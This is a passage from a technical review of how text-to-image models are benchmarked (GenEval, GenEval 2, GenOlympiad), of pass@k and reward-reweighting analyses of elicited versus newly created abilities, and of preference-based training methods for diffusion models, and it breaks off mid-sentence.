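Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked these scores against people's judgements. They generated images with eight models and had three people decide whether each image matched its prompt, which gave 23,226 annotations. The program's scores were close to the human ones for the two oldest models but increasingly too low for newer models, by 17.7 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The table also includes their results for GenEval 2, a harder test. All figures are percentages, and those in the last four columns come from human judgements.

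| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval | GenEval, rewritten prompts | GenEval 2 | GenEval 2, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | 2.5 | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | 4.3 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

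The program has made some errors from the start. When a suitcase is under a table, their boxes overlap so much that the program is likely to reject a correct picture. CLIP can misjudge the colour of an object with holes because the background shows through. Even so, the program agreed with people on 83% of images in 2023. The pictures have changed since then, but the program still uses the same detector and CLIP, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift.

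Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SANEval*. They applied GenEval's scoring to 500 images that people had rated from 1 to 5 and found practically no correlation (−0.030) between the scores and the ratings. Their own replacement scoring method reached only 0.222, and 0.104 when they stopped rounding the average ratings, so automatic scoring of this kind remains weak. The errors affect training as well as model rankings, because developers also use GenEval as a reward.

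The rise from 0.61 to 0.90 therefore understates the improvement. Human judges found that Flux.1-dev, released in August 2024, drew 73.1% of GenEval's scenes correctly from the original prompts and 95.3% when only the wording of the prompts was changed.

### Longer prompts

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts. A part is an object, a property, a count or a relation, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. An image counts as correct only if every part is correct. Half of the 40 kinds of object come from outside COCO, and the counts go up to seven. The parts are combined at random, which produces scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

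The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of the images. Multiplying the parts' chances of being right accounts for most of that gap. If every part had an 85.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, all of them would be right in 62% of three-part prompts and 20% of ten-part prompts. Over the whole test, 38% of images would have every part right.

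The remaining errors are concentrated in counts, positions and verbs such as "chasing". On average, the four newest models were much less reliable at these than at objects and their properties, which they mostly got right. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60% of the time.

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using prompts written to provoke 27 kinds of error, with 25 to 30 prompts for each. People judged the images. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux gave the right colours to the right objects in 93% to 97% of cases, compared with 40% for the older SDXL. Putting colours on the wrong objects was one of DALL-E 2's best-known faults, and it had largely gone in the four newer models. All five models scored between 10% and 50% on spatial relations, between 18%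 and 46% on negation, and zero on counting. GenEval's counting prompts stop at four objects of one kind, so a model can do well on those and fail completely on harder ones.

An image model can score considerably better on GenEval 2 without further training if other software checks its images and directs corrections. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that converts the prompt once into a list of conditions and tests each image against it. The system has the model edit the image if a colour is wrong and start again if the layout is wrong. This raised the score of FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, from 34.16% for a single attempt to 71.46%, using an average of 13.6 generated or edited images per prompt. Correcting specific errors helped far more than drawing 32 images and keeping the one that another model scored highest, which gave 41.60%.

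These percentages come from an automatic score and run higher than the share of fully correct images. A vision-language model estimates the probability p that each of an image's N parts is right, and the score is the geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

An image with ten parts still scores 0.63 if nine are certainly right and the tenth has a 1% probability of being right. In Kamath and colleagues' study, this measure gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people gave it 31.0%. EPIC's gain is large, but it does not mean that 71% of the images were entirely correct.

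### The position in late 2026

By October 2026, Hu and colleagues were looking for where the strongest models still failed. Their test, GenOlympiad, has 801 prompts covering nine kinds of ability. The prompts set exact conditions, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

Each prompt has its own grading program. It starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and gives zero if any answer is no. For the hard questions, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around every die and recording its number. An ordinary script then counts and adds. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which every condition holds. The grading agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 of the hard questions, agreement was 91.5% with the marking step and 68.4%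 when the model answered directly from the picture.

Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image model, 23.9 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. The original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) scored 5.5, although people had accepted 96.7% of its GenEval images. Hu and colleagues picked prompts that are difficult for current models, so low scores were expected and are weak evidence about everyday use. They do show that image models still had plenty of room to improve after GenEval could no longer measure the improvement.

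Two experiments help to locate the missing ability. In one, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, whose strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. In the other, language models drew the pictures themselves by writing web page code that rendered the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5. The table gives strict scores for each kind of ability.

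| Ability | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out something the prompt leaves unstated | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Lettering | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
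| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Diagrams and other symbols | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All tasks | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

In the first five rows, rewriting brought the image model to within three points of the language model's own drawings. In the dice task, for example, someone has to work out that 23 dice can total 131 with sixteen sixes and seven fives. Once the prompt contains that solution, the image model only has to draw it. For many tasks of this sort, GPT-Image-2.5 could already make the picture but lacked the reasoning to decide what should be in it.

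The extra length of the prompts cannot explain the gain, because PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised prompt-rewriting model, raised the overall score by only 0.2 points.

The last four rows are different, most clearly in spatial reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could satisfy 28.2% of those prompts when it controlled the geometry through code, but its written descriptions did not help the image model. The image model's score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with them, a difference of about five tasks if the nine groups are of similar size, which may be chance. Either the descriptions did not capture the geometry precisely enough or the image model could not follow them. The experiment does not show which, but in either case the difficulty arises after the reasoning, in turning the plan into a picture.

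The language models had some advantages in the test. They had internet access, which may have helped with world knowledge, and Hu and colleagues had looked for prompts that are difficult for image models. The program also drops a task when it cannot mark the evidence reliably. This happened more often with weaker models, so the scores do not all cover the same tasks. The pictures drawn with code were also less attractive. An automatic judge gave both language models 4.61 out of 10 for looks, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro.

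### Can scaling fix counting, negation and spatial relations?

In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey that first appeared in November 2025, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) give three reasons why image models fail at counting, negation and spatial relations: the training captions rarely contain such cases, the networks do not suit discrete logic, and the usual measures reward pictures that look plausible. They conclude that "simple scaling" and current remedies will not fix these failures, and that models need new ways of representing and reasoning about a scene.

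Words such as "no" and "without" occur in about 0.4% of captions in COCO and 0.6% in LAION-400M, a large collection from the web. Fewer than 2% of training examples show more than five of something. Better data may therefore be a remedy, and work on DALL-E 3 had already shown that changing the captions changes what a model can do after training on the same pictures.

The survey cites the papers on Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 for its claim about scale. The DALL-E 3 paper cannot support the claim, because OpenAI changed the captions and other features along with the size. Hayes and colleagues' results are better evidence. The large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 did better overall than the medium one, 40% against 31%, but it was barely better at the three skills the survey discusses. Both versions scored zero on counting and 46.43% on negation. On spatial relations, the large version got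 seven of 30 prompts right and the medium version got five.

Later commercial models did improve on two of these failures. On GenOlympiad's tasks about quantity, the strict score rose from 2.7 for GPT-Image-1 to 13.2 for GPT-Image-2.5, and from 1.3 for Nano Banana to 17.1 for Nano Banana Pro. On spatial tasks, it rose from 1.3 to 18.4 between the two GPT-Image models and from 5.5 to 11.2 between the two Nano Banana models. These gains are evidence against a fixed limit, though the scores are still low and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from model size.

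GenEval 2 results also weigh against the survey's argument that skills interfere with each other when combined. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate this with three skills that each succeed 70% of the time. If errors were independent, 34% of images would be fully correct, but they put the actual figure at about 20%. GenEval 2 shows no shortfall of that size. Qwen-Image scores 35.8%, close to the 38% expected from independent errors, and Flux.1-dev scores 29.5%, slightly above the 27% expected from its own average. The calculation is rough because it treats all parts of a prompt as equally difficult. It would also miss interference that makes every part harder in a longer prompt.

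Their point about discrete logic has held up better. They argue that a network which produces a whole picture at once has no step in which it counts. Code has such a step, since a loop that runs 23 times draws 23 dice. GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code, scored 40.8 on quantity, more than twice the score of any image model. EPIC's list of conditions is also the kind of explicit structure that the survey recommends. Yet GPT-6 Astra is a general language model, and Hu and colleagues needed only an instruction to make it draw with code. Explicit counting helps, which fits the survey's argument, but an image system can get it by handing part of the job to a language model, without a new kind of image network.

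Negation is the least settled of the three. GenEval 2 leaves it out and GenOlympiad has no separate category for it, so neither shows whether current models would still draw the umbrellas that DALL-E 2 drew in 2022. Rewriting could hide the problem, because a rewritten prompt can describe two people drenched by rain without mentioning an umbrella. A direct test would train the same image network at several sizes, once with ordinary captions and once with many captions that state what is absent, then give it prompts containing "no" with rewriting switched off.

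## How can one tell a new ability from an old one made more reliable?

With only one attempt per task, researchers cannot tell an ability a model lacks from one it rarely shows. They therefore give the model many attempts at each task, before and after training, and compare how the share of tasks it solves at least once grows with the number of attempts.

### Success within k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

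pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's score on a test is the average of this value over all the problems. When k = 1, the score is the ordinary success rate.

Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator that later studies adopted. They were testing Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. For each problem they drew n = 200 programs, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

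pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and k = 5. Half of all groups of five include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives only 41%, because that formula allows the same failed attempt to be drawn more than once. Over many repetitions the simpler formula comes out too low on average, while the estimator is right on average.

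Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

Best-of-N also draws many outputs, but keeps only the one that a scorer, called the picker, ranks highest. With a perfect picker, its score equals pass@N. Chen and colleagues measured how much an imperfect picker loses, using a version of Codex with extra training. In 100 attempts per problem, the model wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When they kept only the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, that program was correct for 44.5%.

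Best-of-N is closer to what a user gets, but it can miss correct outputs that the model produced. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used pass@k to compare language models before and after reinforcement learning.

### When the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models led at k = 1, but their base models caught up and often overtook them at large k. This can happen when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and the other never. Pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

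If the base model catches up with the trained model as the number of attempts, k, grows but doesn't overtake it, the training probably improved reliability with little loss of ability. If the trained model stays ahead at every k the researchers can test, it may have gained an ability, or the base model may just need more attempts. Two models can also have the same average score but solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model had solved.

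The curves can cross without any training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, generated up to 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, changing only the strength of classifier-free guidance. They scored each group of k images by its best member. Strong guidance (a scale of 7) scored best for single images, but as k grew, a scale of 3.5 soon overtook it, and eventually so did a scale of 1, which means no extra guidance.

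Temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its tokens, has a similar effect. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing a model before and after training can therefore mislead if the sampling settings suit one version better than the other.

### How reward training changes the odds

It is possible to calculate how much reward training can achieve just by making existing outputs more likely. Let p₀(y) be the chance that the model gives output y to a certain prompt before the training, q(y) the chance afterwards, and R(y) the reward. Written out in full, the quantity that RLHF maximises is

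Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)].

The best solution is

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, q*(y) is proportional to p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

To prove this, rearrange the solution to get R(y) = β log[q*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z, and put that in place of R(y) in the objective. The p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

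Only the divergence depends on q. It is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the only best solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and works out the case of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then multiplies the probability of every correct output by e^(1/β) and rescales the total. If s is the success rate before training and s′ the rate afterwards,

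s′ / (1 − s′) = e^(1/β) × s / (1 − s).

Taking logarithms shows that training adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. It adds the same amount on every prompt, easy or hard.

With β = 0.25, the log-odds rise by 4, so the odds become about 55 times as high. The table shows the effect on four prompts.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Chance of a success in 32 attempts, before | Chance of a success in 32 attempts, after |
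|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 53% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 82% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0055% | 0.0032% | 0.17% |

The 2% row could be the image model that draws a crab made of cheese correctly once in fifty tries. Before training, it had a 48% chance of drawing at least one correct picture in 32 attempts. After training, it succeeds on more than half of single attempts, which looks like a new skill even though the old model could already do it. The one-in-a-million rate rises about 55-fold, but only to about 0.005%, so most tests would show no change.

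In the 0.1% row, pass@32 rises from 3.2% to 82%, although the training has only reweighted outputs the model could already give. The trained model's lead at k = 32 is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless the base model is also tested with more attempts. The formula implies that with e^(1/β) times as many attempts, here about 55 times, the base model does at least as well as the ideal trained model on every prompt.

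That number grows quickly as β shrinks. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, and a one-in-a-million success rate would become 99.8%. Matching that by running the base model repeatedly would be impractical. So the formula does not prove that reward training only brings out what was already within reach. Whether that is true depends on β and on whether real training can get close to the ideal solution.

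### How real training differs from the formula

In practice, a model learns only from outputs it generates during training. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, only about 0.0016% of groups of 16 would contain a correct answer.

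GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that this changes the amount added to the original model's log-odds from 1/β to approximately

(1/β) × 1 / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the current success rate. This is 2/β when the model succeeds half the time and about 7/β when it succeeds 2% of the time, so GRPO pushes harder on prompts where success is rare. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that, with right-or-wrong rewards, learning adds up step by step in log-odds.

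These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easier prompts may therefore raise success on a hard prompt for which the network has never earned a reward. It may also worsen performance on other prompts.

Under the ideal formula, success rises on every prompt, so the base model could never overtake the trained one at any k. Dymetman's explanation for why it sometimes does is that a network often cannot represent the ideal distribution, and a small β then pushes it towards a few correct answers that are easy to represent. In his example, a three-token sequence is correct when its first and last tokens match, but the model being trained could condition each token only on the one before it. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% of its probability to one of the nine correct sequences.

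This kind of collapse does not lower pass@k on the prompt where it happens, because the remaining answer is correct. It can explain why a base model overtakes the trained one only if training also narrows the answers to other prompts, where the favoured kind of answer fails.

### Accessible support

A language model gives almost every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so asking whether it could ever produce a given output is not much use. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask instead which behaviours it can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training, and call this set the model's accessible support. Post-training elicits a capability if it works within this set, and creates one if it changes the set.

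In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the model already produces the desired behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training examples cover that behaviour well. Much format and style training fits this description, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may give similar results here.

In *tail reweighting*, correct outputs are rare but turn up in a larger sample, as with the 2% prompt. Li and Liu consider this the easiest case to mistake for the creation of a new ability, because test scores can jump. They also warn against comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary examples, since reinforcement learning has the advantage of a reward that picks out rare successes. It is fairer to compare it with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, selected by a checker.

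*Barrier-crossing discovery* involves a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. The model then gets all ten right about once in a million attempts. But if a program can check every step and keep the correct ones, the model needs about four tries per step, or 40 in all. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment can all help a model find such solutions. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities this way, but they credit the whole process, not the reward alone.

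In *unsupported regimes*, neither the training examples nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so there is nothing to copy or reward. Learning the behaviour requires a change such as more data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture.

The line between a tail and a barrier is not sharp, because the ten-step solution is also an output with a probability of one in a million. In practice, the useful difference is whether something can detect partial progress.

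The reweighting formula cannot distinguish elicitation from creation either. Li and Liu show that it can also describe supervised fine-tuning, if the reward for an output is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the training examples to its probability under the base model. The formula fails only when the base model's probability is exactly zero, which is rare in a language model. Li and Liu offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, but they give no single way to measure it.

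### Whole solutions and component skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before post-training, how often the base model produces a whole correct solution and whether it has the separate skills that the solution requires. For an image prompt such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", those skills might be drawing a pink pig, drawing exactly three animals, and drawing one animal jumping over another. Qu developed the framework for language models, whose written solutions are easier to divide into steps.

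To measure whole solutions, researchers generate many attempts at each problem and estimate pass@k at the largest k their budget allows. They also read a sample of the successful attempts to see how many reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

To measure component skills, researchers divide correct solutions from people, programs or stronger models into steps. They give the base model the correct situation before a step, tell it which operation to perform, and record how often it succeeds. The score is the lowest success rate among the steps, because one unreliable skill can spoil the whole solution.

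Qu adds a test that gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest:

composition gap = success with t steps supplied − success with none supplied.

A large gap suggests that the model has trouble putting the solution together on its own. The two main measurements lead to three regimes.

| Regime | Whole solutions | Component skills | Expected result of reinforcement learning | Suggested training |
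|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | Large gain at small k, little at large k | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Present | Gains at both small and large k, if the model finds any successes to learn from | Examples of combined skills, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | Missing or unreliable | Little or no reward to learn from | Teaching the missing skills first |

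Sometimes a model solves whole problems but fails tests of their component skills. Qu calls this a *diagnostic mismatch* and treats it as a reason to check the measurements. The model may have used another method, memorised the answer or found a shortcut, or the skill tests may be faulty.

In the composition-limited regime, a model has every component skill but no whole solution within reach. If it later succeeds, Li and Liu's account would say that its accessible support had grown, and Qu's measurements would add that it had gained the ability to combine skills it already had. But Qu's experiments with small language models did not establish that measuring component skills predicts the results of training better than measuring whole solutions alone.

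### Failed attempts, lucky guesses and budgets

No number of failed attempts can prove that an ability is absent. If all n attempts fail, the success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be 0.29%, which would rise to about 14% under the reweighting formula with β = 0.25. A model could therefore go from no successes in a thousand attempts to about one success in seven without gaining a new ability. To establish a rate below one in a million, researchers would need about three million failures in a row.

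Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, Yue and colleagues removed problems that were easy to guess and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge clearly. Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a program that has to pass a good set of tests.

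An image judge that accepts wrong pictures can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. If the judge wrongly accepts one picture in a thousand, a model that never draws the scene correctly will still appear to succeed in 23% of runs of 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues measured this error by pairing images with the wrong prompts. GenEval 2's scoring method accepted one of 3,200 such pairs, which would give an apparent pass@256 of about 8% on a prompt the model can never satisfy. They also repeated their comparisons with a stricter measure that requires two successes, and most of their conclusions held.

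Mismatched pictures are easy to reject, however. A judge is more likely to accept a near miss, such as a horse beside an astronaut instead of on top of one. If it makes that mistake regularly, requiring two successes will not help. Wang and colleagues also counted a GenEval 2 image as a success if it scored 0.3, which an image with one clearly wrong part can reach. Their pass@k results on that test therefore measure whether a model can produce a mostly correct picture in k attempts.

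Finally, whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The model with a 2% success rate would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that with unlimited attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. For most comparisons, they allowed up to 1,024 attempts, which they considered practical.

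Qu recommends setting the threshold for "within reach" before training and relating it to the number of attempts the training will make. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts may be within reach of a researcher with a large computing budget, but training that samples 16 answers per prompt will almost never find it.

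## How are image models trained on human preferences?

The calculations above assume a reward already exists. Developers of image models first had to find one, because no program can check whether an image is attractive the way it can check a sum. From 2023 they tried several ways of training models on people's judgements. The same methods also worked with rewards unrelated to taste.

### Fine-tuning on chosen images

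In the simplest method, which needs no reward, people pick out good pictures and developers continue ordinary training on those. *Emu* (2023), a paper on an image model from Meta, reports that training on between a few hundred and a few thousand hand-picked images made the model's output more attractive without narrowing the range of things it could draw. The gain probably came from steering the model towards a look it could already produce, since so few images can hardly teach it much about the world.

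Developers still fine-tune models on chosen images. For *JoyAI-Image*, a 2026 model from the Chinese retailer JD, annotators score each candidate picture on visual appeal (50% of the total), the amount and variety of its content (30%) and the consistency of its style (20%). None of these criteria involves the prompt. The team also fine-tuned the model on thousands of annotated examples to improve its lettering and its drawing of one subject from several angles. Fine-tuning on chosen images can therefore be used to improve either the look of a model's pictures or its skills, depending on who chooses the images and why.

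Its main weakness is that the model sees only good examples, and learns nothing from the pictures people turned down.

### Reward models for pictures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected prompts written by real users and four to nine generated images for each. Trained annotators rated every image for its match with the prompt, its visual fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. Over two months, the rankings produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The researchers used these pairs to train a network, also called ImageReward, to score images, with the same training objective as a language model's reward model. ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is close to the limit for this kind of data, since two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time on a separate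 set of prompts.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Users of a free web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers fine-tuned a version of CLIP on a training set of 583,747 choices by 4,375 people. The resulting model, PickScore, predicts which image users would choose from the similarity between the prompt's vector and each image's vector. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes a third scorer from 2023, the Human Preference Score (HPS). It reports that the developers of HPS trained a classifier on a large set of human choices and used the classifier to improve Stable Diffusion.

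PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices on held-out data from the web app, compared with 66.7% for HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for random answers. Predictions earned half a point when only the user or only the scorer declared a tie. Human experts scored 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, so PickScore's higher score does not show that it judges images better than they do.

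Users of the app never had to explain a choice, and their reasons clearly varied. On the same test, ordinary CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches the text, scored 60.8%. A predictor of beauty that ignores the prompt did no better than random answers. On ImageReward's test, the beauty predictor did better than CLIP, scoring 57.4% to CLIP's 54.8%. Neither prompt match nor beauty alone predicts preferences well. Xu and colleagues describe reward models like theirs as measuring a mixture of prompt match, visual fidelity and beauty. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely.

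A reward model is useful even without further training of the image model, because it can pick the best of several generated images, a method called Best-of-N. Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per request, with different starting noise and slightly different wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Raters preferred it to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Reward training aims to produce images like that in one attempt.

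### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Xu and colleagues' reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change in the picture would change the score, then adjust the image network to raise the score. Their method, reward feedback learning, does this at a randomly chosen step near the end of denoising, when the picture's likely quality has become clear. On real users' prompts, evaluators preferred the trained model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

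Reinforcement learning works with any score, including one computed by an ordinary program. But it requires calculating the probability of the model's output, so that training can raise or lower it. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. Calculating it for a diffusion model is impractical, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every path of noise that could have led to the finished picture.

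Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Many samplers add a little random noise at every step, so the next, slightly cleaner picture is a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts. The probability of that draw is easy to calculate. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), changes the network's parameters in the direction

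average of r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where r is the reward, c the prompt, x₀ the finished picture, xₜ the noisy picture with t steps to go, and ∇ the direction of steepest increase. The sum runs over all the steps. A high score at the end makes every step that led to it more probable.

Black and colleagues used this algorithm with very different rewards. One was the picture's compressed file size, which they tried to minimize in one run and maximize in another. They chose it because captions rarely mention file size, so prompts can't ask for it. Another was the score from a beauty predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. This predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the picture shows the right thing. For a third reward, a vision-language model described the picture, and a program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered, without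 considering the picture's beauty.

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a similar algorithm with ImageReward as the score and added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, as developers do for language models. This divergence cannot be calculated directly for finished images, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which is easy to calculate and which they proved is never smaller than the divergence for finished images.

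The same paper also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of the original model's pictures, weighted by reward. Supervised fine-tuning tends to produce oversaturated images. Reinforcement learning, which scores new pictures as the model changes, generally produced better images that matched their prompts more closely.

### Learning directly from pairs

Diffusion-DPO does without a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, credit it as the first method to do so for diffusion models. The program takes a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt and adds noise to both. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original each predict the noise. For each image, let

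d = (squared error of the original) − (squared error of the model in training).

A positive d means that the new model has become better at reconstructing that image. The loss is

−log σ( κ [ d(preferred) − d(rejected) ] ),

where κ combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. A variant called D3PO uses noisy pictures from the model's own denoising instead of adding noise to finished ones, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).

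Preference training for image models usually uses choices people made in the Pick-a-Pic app. The second version of this dataset has about 900,000 pairs of pictures. Diffusion-DPO trains a model to favour whatever distinguishes the chosen pictures from the rejected ones, without separating beauty from fidelity to the prompt.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of d. It can fall even while the model gets worse at both images, provided it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed how training can go wrong in a toy problem with eight clusters of points, half of them labelled as preferred. Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and after long training it collapsed. They suggest training only briefly, then exaggerating the result when generating:

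prediction = original + w × (tuned − original).

The idea behind classifier-free guidance can be applied to human preferences instead of the prompt, which lets a user choose how strongly other people's taste affects the picture.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, object to the assumption, shared by Diffusion-DPO and the usual reward models, that one score per image can explain every choice. Suppose three raters with different priorities rank three images from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Such cycles are a particular risk when some raters care most about beauty and others about accuracy.

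### Flow-GRPO, step by step

Newer image models use flow matching, which normally has no randomness after the starting noise, so there are no choices at individual steps for reinforcement learning to make more or less probable. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add fresh noise at each step and correct the network's predicted direction to compensate, so that in theory the model still produces the same distribution of images. This allowed them to apply GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

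A round of training starts by generating a group of 24 images for one prompt, with 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40. The images are rougher, but that is acceptable because the algorithm only compares them with each other. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast.

The program scores each image and compares it with its group:

A = (image's score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

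For prompts that specify a count, the score is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the number requested. If the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and a small group of four images shows four, three, two and five giraffes, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. The average is 0.75, and the values of A are about 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. Partial credit helps on hard prompts because the model can still learn from a group with no correct image if some images are closer than others.

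The program then updates the network to make the steps behind good images more probable and the steps behind bad ones less so. For each step, let ρ be its probability under the updated network divided by its probability when the program drew the image. The update maximises the average of

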